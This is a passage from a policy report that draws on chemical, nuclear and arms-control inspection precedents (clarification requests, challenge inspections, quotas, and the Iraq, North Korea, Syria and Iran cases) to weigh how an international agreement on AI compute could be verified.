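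Russia called the second such meeting in June 2022, over American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Many of the documents it presented as secret had been on public websites for years, according to Zanders, and the UN's disarmament office had no indication of a violation. In 2018 Georgia had responded to similar Russian accusations by organising a visit for other states to a laboratory in Tbilisi, but Russia dismissed the invitation because such visits have no formal status under the convention. Clarification is unlikely to satisfy a government that makes an accusation in bad faith.

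### How often clarification settles the matter

There seems to be no published count of successful clarifications, and compiling one would be difficult because governments that settle a question privately have little reason to announce it. The best general assessment for the chemical convention is *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019), another UNIDIR study. Until the chemical attacks in Syria and in Salisbury, England, members generally raised concerns directly with each other or through the Council's ordinary work. Trapp, who helped negotiate the convention as a technical adviser and then spent 13 years at the OPCW, judges that this worked reasonably well, though sometimes slowly. The study gives no figures for how many concerns members raised or how many had innocent explanations.

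States hardly used the formal route. Naidu Gade, a former OPCW chief inspector, reports in *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* (2013) that the organisation received no clarification requests in its first 16 years, and attributes this to trust among the members. Trapp's account suggests that embarrassment also mattered. Governments had to weigh the political consequences of a formal procedure, and the OPCW in many cases avoided the term "non-compliance" so as not to create animosity.

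Much of what the informal methods fixed was missing paperwork. At the end of 1999 almost a third of the members' initial declarations were still outstanding, often because governments had not understood their obligations or lacked the staff and laws to meet them. OPCW officials sent reminders, offered training and visited capitals. These methods worked well for honest mistakes, which would probably make up most of the discrepancies in a new register of AI chips, but their record is little evidence of how a government would respond if it had built a secret cluster.

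The few public cases of suspected serious violations are discouraging. After the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was attacked with the nerve agent Novichok in Salisbury in 2018, Britain demanded an explanation from Moscow without following Article IX, as Trapp points out. Russia itself proposed using the article. In October 2021 Britain used it, on behalf of 45 states, to ask Russia about the Novichok poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Meier and Kelle (2021) argue that the request was as mild as it could be. It treated the attack as a possible failure of Russian law enforcement, which gave Moscow a way to cooperate without admitting to a state weapons programme.

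Russia responded two days later with a 235-page document and questions of its own. Britain, France, Germany and Sweden answered on 18 October. Russia acknowledged that they had met the treaty's deadline but called their answers "bereft of substance" (Russian Federation, 2021). Britain repeated its request in November. Russia replied in *Request for Circulation of a Document at the Ninety-Ninth Session* (Russian Federation, 2021), quoting the ten-day rule back to the four governments and asking, among other things, who had accompanied Navalny on the flight to Berlin.

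Jakob's *Chemical arms control and disarmament* records that by the end of 2021 each side considered the other's answers insufficient. The ten-day rule had produced prompt replies but very little information. Governments still use it, however. In March 2026 Ukraine supported a new Article IX request to Russia, this time about Navalny's alleged poisoning in custody with another highly toxic substance, epibatidine (Ukraine, 2026).

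### Whether asking gives a violator time to clean up

The main objection to consultation is that it warns a violator, and evidence of AI training can disappear quickly. Staff can delete a cluster's logs in minutes and copy a trained model to another site within hours. Ten thousand H100s fill about 1,250 ordinary eight-chip servers, and a determined crew could probably load those onto lorries within ten days. The cooling towers and power lines would take longer to remove, but they do not show what the chips were computing.

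Delay does more harm when the evidence is short-lived. The Soviet Union could not hide a giant radar, so six years of argument did not weaken the American case. In the Cuban dispute, Soutar cited the passage of time as one reason for not reaching a conclusion after little more than a year.

The usual reply is that letters spare innocent owners an inspection, and most flagged owners are innocent. To weigh that benefit against the delay, suppose, as in the earlier example, that 15 of 100 flagged sites are in violation and that letters clear four in five innocent owners but no violators. Suppose also that an immediate inspection finds proof at 80% of the sites in violation, while an inspection ten days after a letter finds it at 50%.

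If the verifier inspects every site at once, it catches 12 violators and visits 85 innocent owners. If it sends letters first, it catches 7.5 violators on average and visits only 17 innocent owners. Sending letters first therefore spares 68 innocent owners a visit but lets 4.5 more violators escape, or about 15 owners spared for each additional violator missed.

That may well be a bad trade when the violation is serious. But if the evidence is durable and waiting reduces the chance of finding proof only from 80% to 75%, the verifier spares about 90 innocent owners an inspection for each violator it fails to catch. If half of the flagged sites are guilty and the evidence disappears quickly, it spares fewer than three. So it makes sense to ask first when the suspicion is weak or the evidence will last, and to go straight to an inspection when the suspicion is strong and the evidence could disappear.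 Both the chemical convention and the Additional Protocol allow this.

The requesting government can also watch the site by satellite, taking pictures before it sends the question and until the answer arrives. If the pictures showed lorries emptying the building in the week after the question was sent, that would be a strong reason to inspect. They would not show whether someone had deleted the logs, though.

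Defenders of consultation can also argue that a false answer on the record is itself evidence. The best example is Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet Union gave a specific explanation that visitors and experts could test, and when it failed, the Soviet position became much harder to defend. But this works only if outsiders can check the answer. After an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, the United States consulted Moscow under the Biological Weapons Convention, with little success. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Boris Yeltsin did not acknowledge the military's responsibility until 1992. In the Navalny case, Russia mostly replied with questions, which could not be shown to be false.

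A request for clarification should ask for specific facts, such as the chips' serial numbers and locations. If the state then names a warehouse and the chips are not there, the case for an inspection becomes much stronger. The lie would not prove that anyone had trained a forbidden model, because the state might instead be hiding a computer that simulates nuclear weapons.

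## How a short-notice inspection is authorised and how fast it moves

If a government's answers leave serious doubt, someone has to decide whether inspectors may go to the site. Some treaties leave this decision largely to the accusing state, some require other governments to vote for the inspection, and some let the inspectorate decide. Speed also matters, because the hardware may have been removed by the time inspectors arrive.

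### Who has to agree

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused government has a legal duty to admit the inspectors. The United States proposed this in 1984. Smithson's *Still Rudderless* recounts that Vice-President George Bush went to Geneva to present a draft that allowed inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal. The draft shocked other governments because the United States and the Soviet Union had not yet allowed each other even routine inspections. The final convention keeps the duty to admit inspectors but lets the host negotiate what they see inside.

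Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accusing state sends its request to the OPCW's Executive Council and Director-General at the same time. The Director-General checks that the request contains the required information but does not judge how convincing it is. The Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members vote against it within 12 hours because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The Council has 41 members, so this takes 31 votes, and neither the accusing state nor the accused state may vote. The Council can keep discussing the case after that, but this must not delay the inspectors.

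The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has the opposite rule. An inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members its Executive Council would have, or about 59%, vote for it (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1996). The council has 96 hours to decide, and the accused state has 72 hours to explain itself, so its answer should arrive before the vote.

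*Article IV*, a US government commentary kept online by the Federation of American Scientists, describes the 30-vote rule as a compromise. Some negotiators wanted a "red light" system, in which every inspection would proceed unless the council voted against it. Others wanted a "green light" system, in which an inspection would need a vote in favour, and some of them wanted to require a two-thirds majority. The final rule is a green light system with a threshold slightly below two-thirds.

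Nobody has used this procedure, because the treaty is not in force. Forty-four named states must ratify it first, and nine of them had not done so by the end of 2008 (Johnson 2009, *Unfinished Business*). Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

### Special inspections and the IAEA's Board

In the nuclear field, the International Atomic Energy Agency itself can request a special inspection when it considers the information it has, including the state's explanations, inadequate for its work. Inspectors can then make extra visits or ask to see places that routine inspections do not cover.

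The IAEA's model safeguards agreement requires the state and the Agency to consult at once. The Agency may then obtain the additional access "in agreement with the State", so at this stage the suspected state must consent to the inspection.

A state that refuses can take the matter to the Agency's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, or either side can go to arbitration. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. At each step, a party has to wait 30 days before asking the President of the International Court of Justice to fill a vacancy, so an obstructive state could delay the tribunal's formation by about 60 days.

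The Board can bypass these steps if it decides that action by the state is "essential and urgent" to verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. It can then call on the state to act without delay, even while arbitration is under way. It did this over North Korea in February 1993, 16 days after the Director General had asked for access to two sites, according to a United Nations document. If the state still refuses, the Board can report to the UN Security Council that the Agency cannot verify the state's compliance, but it cannot force the state to let inspectors in.

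The model agreement sets no deadline for the consultations or for the Board's decision, so special inspections are an uncertain way to catch anything a violator could move or erase.

### A suspect with powerful friends

To see how much the voting rule matters, suppose that a council of 51 governments, including the accuser and the suspect, makes each kind of decision. Of the other 49, 20 want an inspection, 18 are friends of the suspect and oppose it, and 11 abstain to stay out of the quarrel.

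| Rule | What the rule requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 39 votes to stop the inspection | Only 18 vote to stop it, so it goes ahead |
| Test-ban treaty | 30 votes to approve the inspection | Only 20 approve, so it does not happen |
| IAEA Board | More votes for than against | The Board calls on the state to admit inspectors |

The Board ordinarily decides by a simple majority of those voting. The accuser and the suspect could vote there too, which would make the result 21 to 19.

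An abstention helps the suspect under the test-ban rule, where the accuser needs 30 votes, but helps the accuser under the chemical rule. The difference matters greatly to a suspect with a powerful ally, because the ally might find it hard to persuade a small country to vote publicly that an accusation is frivolous, but fairly easy to persuade it to abstain.

To block the chemical inspection, the suspect would need all 11 abstainers and 10 of the 20 supporting governments, but it needs no other government's help to block the test-ban inspection. The Board's vote would also fail, by 18 to 19, if the ally persuaded three of the 20 supporters to abstain.

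A red-light rule makes it easier to demand an inspection out of spite or for espionage. States that have many secrets to protect, or that expect to be accused often, therefore have reason to prefer a green-light rule. The United States and China would probably both be in that position under an AI agreement, but each would also want the other's sites to be easy to inspect.

### The chemical clock, hour by hour

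Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable for a challenge inspection. Most deadlines run from the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry, usually an airport. The table gives the latest permitted times for a site the state has never declared.

| Hours after arrival | What happens |
|---|---|
| −12 | The Director-General tells the state which site the inspectors will visit |
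| 0 | The inspectors arrive and present their mandate |
| 12 | The state starts recording all vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 | The inspectors reach the perimeter and start watching the exits themselves |
| 108 | The state gives the inspectors access to the site |
| 192 | The inspection ends, after at most 84 hours inside, unless the state agrees to extend it |

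The accuser may leave the site's location out of its first request and supply it just in time for the 12-hour notice. This gives the accused less warning if the first request leaks.

The perimeter is the boundary around the area to be inspected. The accuser draws it at least 10 metres outside any building, and it may not cut through an existing security fence. A host that objects can propose an alternative, which must contain the whole requested area. The host can therefore only move the inspectors' starting line further out, normally by a short distance, and cannot use this procedure to exclude a building.

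If the two sides still disagree after 24 hours, the host must take the inspectors to its own proposed line, where the two sides can negotiate for another 72 hours. If they still can't agree, the host's line becomes final. By hour 108 (the 36 hours allowed for reaching the site plus the 72 hours of negotiation), the host must nevertheless give the inspectors access within the area originally requested.

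While they wait, the inspectors can photograph vehicles leaving the site, search them within negotiated limits, and take air, soil and waste-water samples in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter.

In the slowest case, the host has 120 hours between learning the location and letting inspectors in. For most declared facilities, it has only about 39 hours, because the inspectors must reach the site within 24 hours of landing and the briefing there may take no more than three hours. Undeclared sites get more time, even though they are more suspicious, because the inspectors may know nothing about the layout and the host has never prepared the site for visitors.

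#### Whether this would be fast enough for AI

Five days' notice can be long enough to finish a large training run. A developer with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days, so it could start such a run when the notice arrived and finish before the inspectors entered. Daley argues that detecting a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. With 10,000 H100s, the same run would take 29 days, and inspectors could well interrupt it.

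Exit monitoring would probably work better for chips than for models. For the first 24 hours after the notice, nobody has to record what leaves the site. But to remove all 1,250 servers of a 10,000-chip cluster in that time, a crew would have to load about one every 70 seconds, so it might remove only some of them.

The model itself is much easier to remove. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors under the chemical convention may not search people leaving the site or their private cars. Staff could also send the model out over the network. An AI agreement that copied the chemical convention's timetable would therefore need a separate rule to preserve electronic evidence from the moment of notice.

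An inspection agreement for AI compute might also need a duty to pause the suspected cluster. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such duty, and it forbids exit monitoring from unreasonably delaying a facility's normal work. A pause could cost an innocent company a great deal of money, but without one a violator might keep training while the two sides argue about the inspection perimeter.

The test-ban timetable is slower at first, with inspectors due to arrive within six days of the request. They can then stay for 60 days, and the council can extend this by up to 70 more. Some signs of an underground explosion fade quickly, while others can take weeks to find. The voting rule reverses once the inspectors are at work. After a progress report, due within 25 days of approval, the inspection continues unless a majority of all the council's members, which is 26, vote to stop it. The suspected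 state's allies can therefore no longer block the inspection by abstaining, as they can when the council votes on whether to approve it.

### Complementary access in 24 hours or two

Complementary access is the fastest of the treaty procedures discussed here. It allows IAEA inspectors to visit at short notice under the Additional Protocol to nuclear safeguards agreements. The IAEA's staff decide on a visit without a Board vote. They must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice, with reasons. If inspectors are already at a nuclear site for another purpose and want to see a different building there, two hours' notice is enough, and in exceptional circumstances it can be shorter.

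*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) describes how governments arrived at these periods. The Agency's early drafts required no notice for visits to other parts of a site where inspectors were already working. Its officials argued that an inspector who asked what was behind a door in the control room should not have to wait a day. Egypt wanted 48 hours' notice for every visit, and Syria and Saudi Arabia later suggested 48 or 72. Some governments worried about practical problems, such as escorts not having the keys to a building not in daily use.

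The best evidence came from field trials, in which inspectors who asked for access to another place on a site got it within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. The hosts were cooperative, so the trials show that such speed is practical but are weak evidence of how a violator would behave. Under the final text, the Agency alone decides which circumstances are exceptional.

Two hours' notice would work very well if inspectors visiting a declared data centre noticed an unreported hall next door and asked to see it. Nobody would have time to remove much equipment, but someone could still delete logs.

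The Additional Protocol is much weaker at locations the state has not declared. The Agency may ask to go anywhere, but inspectors must first take environmental samples there, and may look around only if the samples do not resolve the question. If the state is "unable" to provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the Agency at a nearby location or by other means. A training run leaves no trace comparable to the uranium that a swab can pick up, so an AI agreement would have to let inspectors into the building from the start.

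The countries that matter most for AI have also accepted less nuclear inspection than others. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2024) counts 143 protocols in force, but those of Russia and China do not allow inspectors into any facility, and the American one excludes activities of direct national security significance. These weak versions did not undermine the system, because all three are recognised nuclear-weapon states and inspections were never meant to show that they had no weapons. An AI agreement between the United States and China could not make the same exception, since the inspections would exist to check those two countries.

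### Quotas and the right to refuse

Two governments that inspect each other have no council to vote on inspections. The Cold War treaties instead gave each side a fixed number of inspections a year, which it could use without accusing anyone. Fixed quotas also worked in agreements among many European states.

| Agreement | Yearly allowance | Could the host refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty (1987), on intermediate-range missiles | 20 for the first three years, 15 for the next five, then 10 for five more | No, but inspectors could go only to listed sites |
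| START I (1991), on long-range nuclear weapons | 15 to check updated data, and 10 to check the number of warheads on missiles | Not at listed sites, but a special visit elsewhere needed the host's agreement |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE (1990) | In the long run, inspections equal to 15% of the units and installations a state had declared | Not at declared sites, but it could refuse a challenge inspection elsewhere |
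| Vienna Document, on military transparency in Europe | Three inspections of a chosen area, at most one by any single state | No, though the host could close off sensitive points |

Most of the agreements also provided for visits beyond these main allowances. The Vienna Document, updated several times since 1990, is a political commitment and is not legally binding.

Under the CFE treaty, a challenge inspection could cover an area of up to 65 square kilometres outside the declared sites. A government could refuse one, but it then had to give all reasonable assurance that the area contained no weapons limited by the treaty. The option to refuse could protect a hidden tank depot as easily as a legitimate secret laboratory.

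The countries that asked for inspections also helped limit where inspectors could go. During the INF negotiations, the United States sought a right to visit suspicious sites beyond the listed ones, but retreated in August 1987. The same right would have let Soviet inspectors into American factories. An AI company might similarly object to a rule that its own government had proposed for use against a rival.

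Quota inspections gradually became routine because an unused inspection lapsed at the end of the year, each visit gave inspectors practice, and a visit implied no accusation for the host to resent. Smithson describes the first inspections under the 1986 European agreement, the forerunner of the Vienna Document, as tense and strictly by the book. After years of visits, asking to see a barracks was routine, but requesting a challenge inspection still meant accusing a government of breaking a treaty.

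Routine inspections can also use up the quota before a suspicion arises. If other governments have used a country's three Vienna Document inspections for the year by March, a government that becomes suspicious in June has to wait until January or find another procedure, so governments have often hurried to make their requests early in the year. A violator could even use up the whole quota by asking three friendly governments to inspect it in January.

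An AI agreement could avoid this by reserving a few inspections for specific suspicions, or by giving each rival its own allowance that nobody else can use. INF and START I had the second arrangement automatically, because only two sides were inspecting each other.

### Three inspections or seven

Quotas also raise the question of how many inspections are enough. The United States and the Soviet Union argued about this for years while negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. In August 1960, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, Moscow proposed three on-site inspections in answer to an American suggestion of 20. In November 1961 it withdrew the idea altogether, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

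A misunderstanding then made matters worse. In the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, the American negotiator Arthur Dean recalled that the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov had asked him, in a short conversation in late October 1962, whether the United States could accept two or three inspections. In December Nikita Khrushchev wrote to John F. Kennedy that Dean had said two to four a year would be enough. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned only a number between eight and ten. The Americans took Khrushchev's offer as an opening bid, when he thought he had met their demand.

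In February 1963 the United States lowered its demand to seven inspections, while the Soviet Union still offered two or three. The Kennedy administration was divided about how many inspections it needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. On 15 July Khrushchev told the American and British negotiators that he would permit no inspections, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* records. The negotiators then turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which needed no inspectors.

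The difference between three and seven inspections could have mattered quite a lot. Suppose seismographs record 50 ambiguous events in a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose events at random. Three inspections would have a 28% chance of reaching at least one secret test, and seven would have a 55% chance. But if better seismographs let analysts first narrow the list to ten events, including all five tests, three inspections would have a 92% chance. Better seismographs could therefore have raised the chance of finding a test by more than four extra inspections would.

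The same is true of data centres. If one of 500 sites belongs to a violator, seven random visits have a 1.4% chance of finding it. If other evidence has narrowed the list to six sites, including the violator's, seven visits are more than enough, and three have a 50% chance of finding it. Negotiators who discuss the quota before they know how well the other evidence works are likely to repeat the argument of 1963. The United States and the Soviet Union had not agreed on inspection procedures either, and an inspection is of little use if the host can choose what the inspectors see.

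### Protection against abusive requests

Whoever can demand a short-notice inspection can use it to disrupt a competitor and perhaps to learn its secrets. The treaties include safeguards against this that apply before, during and after the visit.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accuser must name the rule it thinks the other state has broken, describe the suspected violation and provide all appropriate information supporting its concern. The inspectors may collect only facts relevant to that concern. No citizen of either state may serve on the team. The accuser can send an observer if the host agrees, and the final report will record any refusal.

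The test-ban treaty is stricter about evidence. An inspection request must be based on data from the treaty's own monitoring stations or on technical information from national technical means, such as satellites. According to the US commentary, some governments opposed allowing information from national technical means because countries with better equipment could use it selectively. On its face, the rule would exclude a request based only on a human source. That may be tolerable for nuclear explosions, because seismic stations can detect them, but under the same rule in an AI agreement, a whistleblower's report alone could not justify an inspection.

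The test-ban treaty also doesn't require a state to accept two inspections at once. One inspection can last 130 days, so a similar rule for AI would greatly benefit a violator with two secret clusters.

After a challenge inspection, the OPCW's Executive Council considers whether anyone broke the convention, whether the request was within its scope and whether the accuser abused its right. If it finds abuse, it examines whether the accuser should pay some of the costs. The test-ban council can impose stronger penalties if it rejects a request or ends an inspection because the request was frivolous or abusive. It can charge the accuser for the preparations and suspend its rights to request inspections and serve on the council.

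A financial penalty alone would hardly deter a government that hoped to learn how a rival trains its best models. Losing the right to request inspections would be a stronger deterrent, at least if the government expected to need that right again. But a penalty for every inspection that found nothing would deter honest governments too. In the earlier example, a site still under suspicion after an exchange of letters had a 47% chance of being in violation, so even a careful accuser would be wrong more than half the time. Both treaties sensibly penalise abuse but not honest mistakes.

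The inspected state's allies have more influence at this last stage. The OPCW's Council normally needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41, to decide matters of substance. Fourteen governments can therefore block a finding that a state broke the convention, or that the requesting state abused its right to an inspection, whereas stopping the inspection would have taken 31. They cannot keep the inspectors' report from the other members, because the Director-General must send it to all of them.

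## What happened when access was demanded, refused or never requested

Governments and inspectors have rarely used these powers. By 2010 the IAEA had attempted only two special inspections, in Romania and North Korea, according to *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*, a Belfer Center article by Olli Heinonen, the agency's former head of safeguards. The agency does not appear to have attempted one since. No state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Much of the evidence therefore comes from Iraq and Iran, where inspectors used other powers, and from Syria, where governments chose not to use the strongest ones.

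A demand for access can have three useful outcomes. Inspectors may find out whether the suspicion was true. If the state refuses, an international body may record the refusal. The state may also end the violation and accept normal monitoring again. The table lists these outcomes separately because a case can produce one without the others.

| Case | Time from request to access | What inspectors found | Refusal on record | Compliance restored |
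|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania, 1992 | At most four months | Unreported plutonium experiments | No refusal | Yes |
| North Korea, 1993 | Never got access | Nothing at the two suspected sites | After seven weeks | No |
| Iraq, 1991–98 | From no delay to several weeks | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes | Repeatedly | Partly |
| Syria's reactor, from 2008 | Weeks for the main site, about 16 years for related ones | Unexplained uranium particles | After three years | Not under the old government |
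| Iran, from 2019 | Seven and eight months for two sites | Unexplained uranium particles at three sites | After five months | No |

### Romania and North Korea

Romania's communist government had separated plutonium, which can be used in nuclear weapons, without reporting it. *The IAEA Should Call for a Special Inspection in Syria* (Acton, Fitzpatrick and Goldschmidt, 2009) points out that the new government itself asked the IAEA to inspect after the 1989 revolution. The request came in May 1992, and the Director General reported the results in September. There was no crisis, because the new government wanted to expose what its predecessors had done. The case is good evidence that a special inspection can help an honest government clear its name, but weak evidence about what happens when a government has something to hide.

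Cooperation also made special inspections unnecessary in South Korea and Libya. Both had failed to report nuclear work, but each gave inspectors access to the sites, people and information they asked for.

North Korea did the opposite. It had told the Agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors' samples suggested several operations over several years, and so perhaps much more plutonium. American satellite photographs showed two places at the Yongbyon nuclear centre that looked like stores for the waste from these operations. Samples of the waste could have helped determine how much plutonium North Korea had separated.

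The Director General, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both places on 9 February 1993. North Korea replied that they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found North Korea non-compliant and reported it to the Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty.

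North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June. In a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years, which was a gain. But the agreement postponed inspection of the waste sites until the reactors were well under way, and it collapsed before then. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

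The request led to a recorded refusal within seven weeks, but the original question was never answered. Acton and his co-authors believe that the crisis also made the IAEA hesitant to request special inspections elsewhere, including in cases that warranted them.

### Iraq, where inspectors had force behind them

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council required it to let inspectors go anywhere they chose, and kept economic sanctions in place while they worked. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and an IAEA team looked for the nuclear programme. American aircraft were within easy reach of Baghdad.

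Iraq still refused access in June 1991, when soldiers kept the nuclear inspectors out of a base near Fallujah. The refusal failed because the inspectors were already watching the exits and saw lorries leaving by another gate. They chased the lorries and photographed the load while the soldiers fired warning shots. The lorries were carrying equipment for enriching uranium, and Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme nine days later.

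A year later, UNSCOM inspectors tried to enter the agriculture ministry in Baghdad, where they expected to find documents about missiles. They waited outside for 17 days and then left because they were no longer safe. Another team later entered and found nothing relevant, and nobody knows whether the documents had ever been there.

Inspectors did not expose Iraq's biological weapons programme through entry alone either. Iraq denied having one until July 1995, after inspectors had found that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could plausibly use. This was the same kind of accounting discrepancy as Megaspeed's missing chips, and it gave the inspectors a specific question to press.

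The arrangement ended in December 1998, when the inspectors left shortly before American and British air strikes. They did not return for almost four years. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks long before, mostly in 1991, which means it had obstructed inspectors for much of the decade when it had few weapons left to hide.

For AI, Baker and colleagues raise the idea that a verifier could presume a violation when a government refuses to cooperate. It is reasonable to treat the refusal itself as a breach, but riskier to infer that a secret cluster exists, because a government may refuse out of pride, to protect other secrets, or to make a rival believe that it is stronger than it is.

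Iraq also had some reason to distrust the inspectors. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's monitoring equipment to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Any state with a frontier AI laboratory would probably cite this episode when negotiating who may serve on an inspection team and what equipment the team may bring.

### Syria's destroyed reactor

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in the Syrian desert. The United States said the following April that the building had been a nearly finished nuclear reactor. By then Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building there. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found uranium particles of a type that did not match Syria's declared stock. Syria refused further access, including to three other sites that intelligence and purchasing records linked to the project.

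The IAEA kept asking Syria to cooperate voluntarily. Acton and his co-authors urged the agency to request a special inspection, which would have made the demand legally binding. If Syria refused, they argued, the Board would have enough grounds to find it in non-compliance. The Board could then report the case to the Security Council "for information purposes only", and the Council's members could promise not to punish Syria if it cooperated fully, even if the building had been a reactor.

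Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, said that countries were innocent until proven guilty. Acton and his co-authors replied that a state, unlike a suspect in a police investigation, can stop the investigation by refusing entry. If inspectors need proof before they may demand access, a guilty state can protect itself by withholding the access that would provide the proof.

Heinonen argued again for an inspection in November 2010. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, the Board had decided that special inspections should happen only on rare occasions. Some took this to mean that the Agency should hardly ever request one. Heinonen expected them to be rare anyway, because most states obey the rules, and thought the Agency should use them whenever an investigation reached an impasse.

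The Agency never requested a special inspection, but in May 2011 it concluded that the building was very likely a reactor. In June the Board found Syria in non-compliance, and the Security Council took no action. If the Agency had requested a special inspection, Syria would presumably have refused the inspectors again. The request might have led to the same finding up to two years earlier, but it is hard to see why it would have changed the Security Council's response.

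Inspectors finally took samples at three related locations in 2024, and the Agency reported in September 2025 that those from one location contained particles of processed uranium. By then, Bashar al-Assad's government had fallen. The new authorities said they could not explain the particles, but they let inspectors return to the location and promised full transparency. As in Romania, cooperation improved after the people who might have had something to hide lost power.

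### Iran's undeclared locations

The Iranian case is the best documented because the IAEA has published reports on nearly every step. It concerns four places where Iran may have kept or used undeclared nuclear material, mostly in the years up to 2003.

Inspectors reached the first site, a warehouse at Turquzabad, in February 2019. Israel's prime minister had publicly named it the previous September, and satellite images showed people scraping and landscaping the ground from early November. The inspectors still found uranium particles.

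The Agency sent Iran questions about the other three places in July and August 2019. After receiving no answers, it gave notice in January 2020 that it would take samples at two of the places on 28 and 30 January (IAEA, 2020). Iran refused on 27 January. It wrote the next day that it did not recognise allegations about its past, partly because the Board had adopted a resolution in December 2015 after an earlier inquiry. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* records that this inquiry began with a work plan agreed in 2007.

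Talks in February, April and May achieved nothing. The IAEA reported that in early June Iran said it was willing to satisfy the requests but saw "legal ambiguities", and objected that its position on such a "non-urgent issue" should not be called a denial. On 19 June the Board voted 25 to 2, with seven abstentions, to call on Iran to cooperate, according to the United States Institute of Peace. Iran agreed to both visits in August, and inspectors went to Varamin that month. Radio Farda reported at the end of September that they had reached the second site, which the Agency calls Marivan. Inspectors had waited seven and eight months for visits that normally require 24 hours' notice under the rules.

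The Agency had seen signs that somebody used the time to clean up Marivan, starting in July 2019, the month in which it began sending its questions. But uranium is very hard to remove completely. Samples from Varamin contained processed uranium 16 years after most of the buildings there were demolished. The Agency did not try to sample Lavisan-Shian, the fourth place, because Iran had levelled it so thoroughly in 2003 and 2004.

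A training run leaves no such residue, and an operator with seven months' warning could replace every drive in a data centre. Late access would therefore probably be less useful for AI than it was in the Iranian case.

#### From a finding to a breach, and then to war

The samples showed that nuclear material had been present, but not where it had gone. The Agency believes that some containers left Turquzabad intact in 2018 for an unknown destination. Iran says that workers dismantled all of them on site. It also said in 2023 that it had done everything it could to find out where the particles came from.

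The IAEA stopped pursuing two of the four cases. It decided in 2022 that more work on Lavisan-Shian was unlikely to be fruitful, and in 2023 Iran offered a possible explanation for the particles at Marivan. In February 2025 the IAEA made clear that its view of what had happened at these sites had not changed. A verifier can therefore close a case while still thinking its suspicions are true.

Iran also made the inspectors' work harder by lawful means. In September 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, which its agreement formally permits. Its officials stressed how much inspection they did allow. In 2020 the foreign minister, Javad Zarif, said that over 92% of the Agency's comparable inspections worldwide took place in Iran. Even if that figure is right, inspections of declared facilities could not explain why uranium was found elsewhere.

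In June 2025 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that Iran had still not given technically credible explanations (UN News, 2025). Iran replied in an *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* that there was no evidence of diversion to military purposes. On 12 June, almost six years after the first questions, the Board found Iran in non-compliance.

Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to let inspectors see it. Israel attacked Iran the next day, before the inspectors could visit, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear facilities on 22 June. The Agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency.

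In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA Board adopted another resolution against it. By late February 2026 Iran had nevertheless let inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant in early construction, according to the IAEA, but it had not let them into any damaged facility. American and Israeli strikes resumed on 28 February.

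The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a research group in Washington, says the Agency's June 2026 report shows a near-total loss of monitoring. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, writes that the only inspections in the quarter before the Board's November meeting were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, close to weapons grade, remain unaccounted for. The Agency aims to check such material every month but has not done so since the June 2025 strikes.

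The Isfahan plant is among the facilities that most worry the Agency, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors have never seen it and do not know exactly where it is. Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The Agency maintains that Iran's obligations apply even while the threats continue.

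The Agency's February 2026 report describes requests for ordinary inspections and for checks of building designs, but no request for a special inspection. Such a request would add little now, because Iran is refusing much of the routine access it is already required to give.

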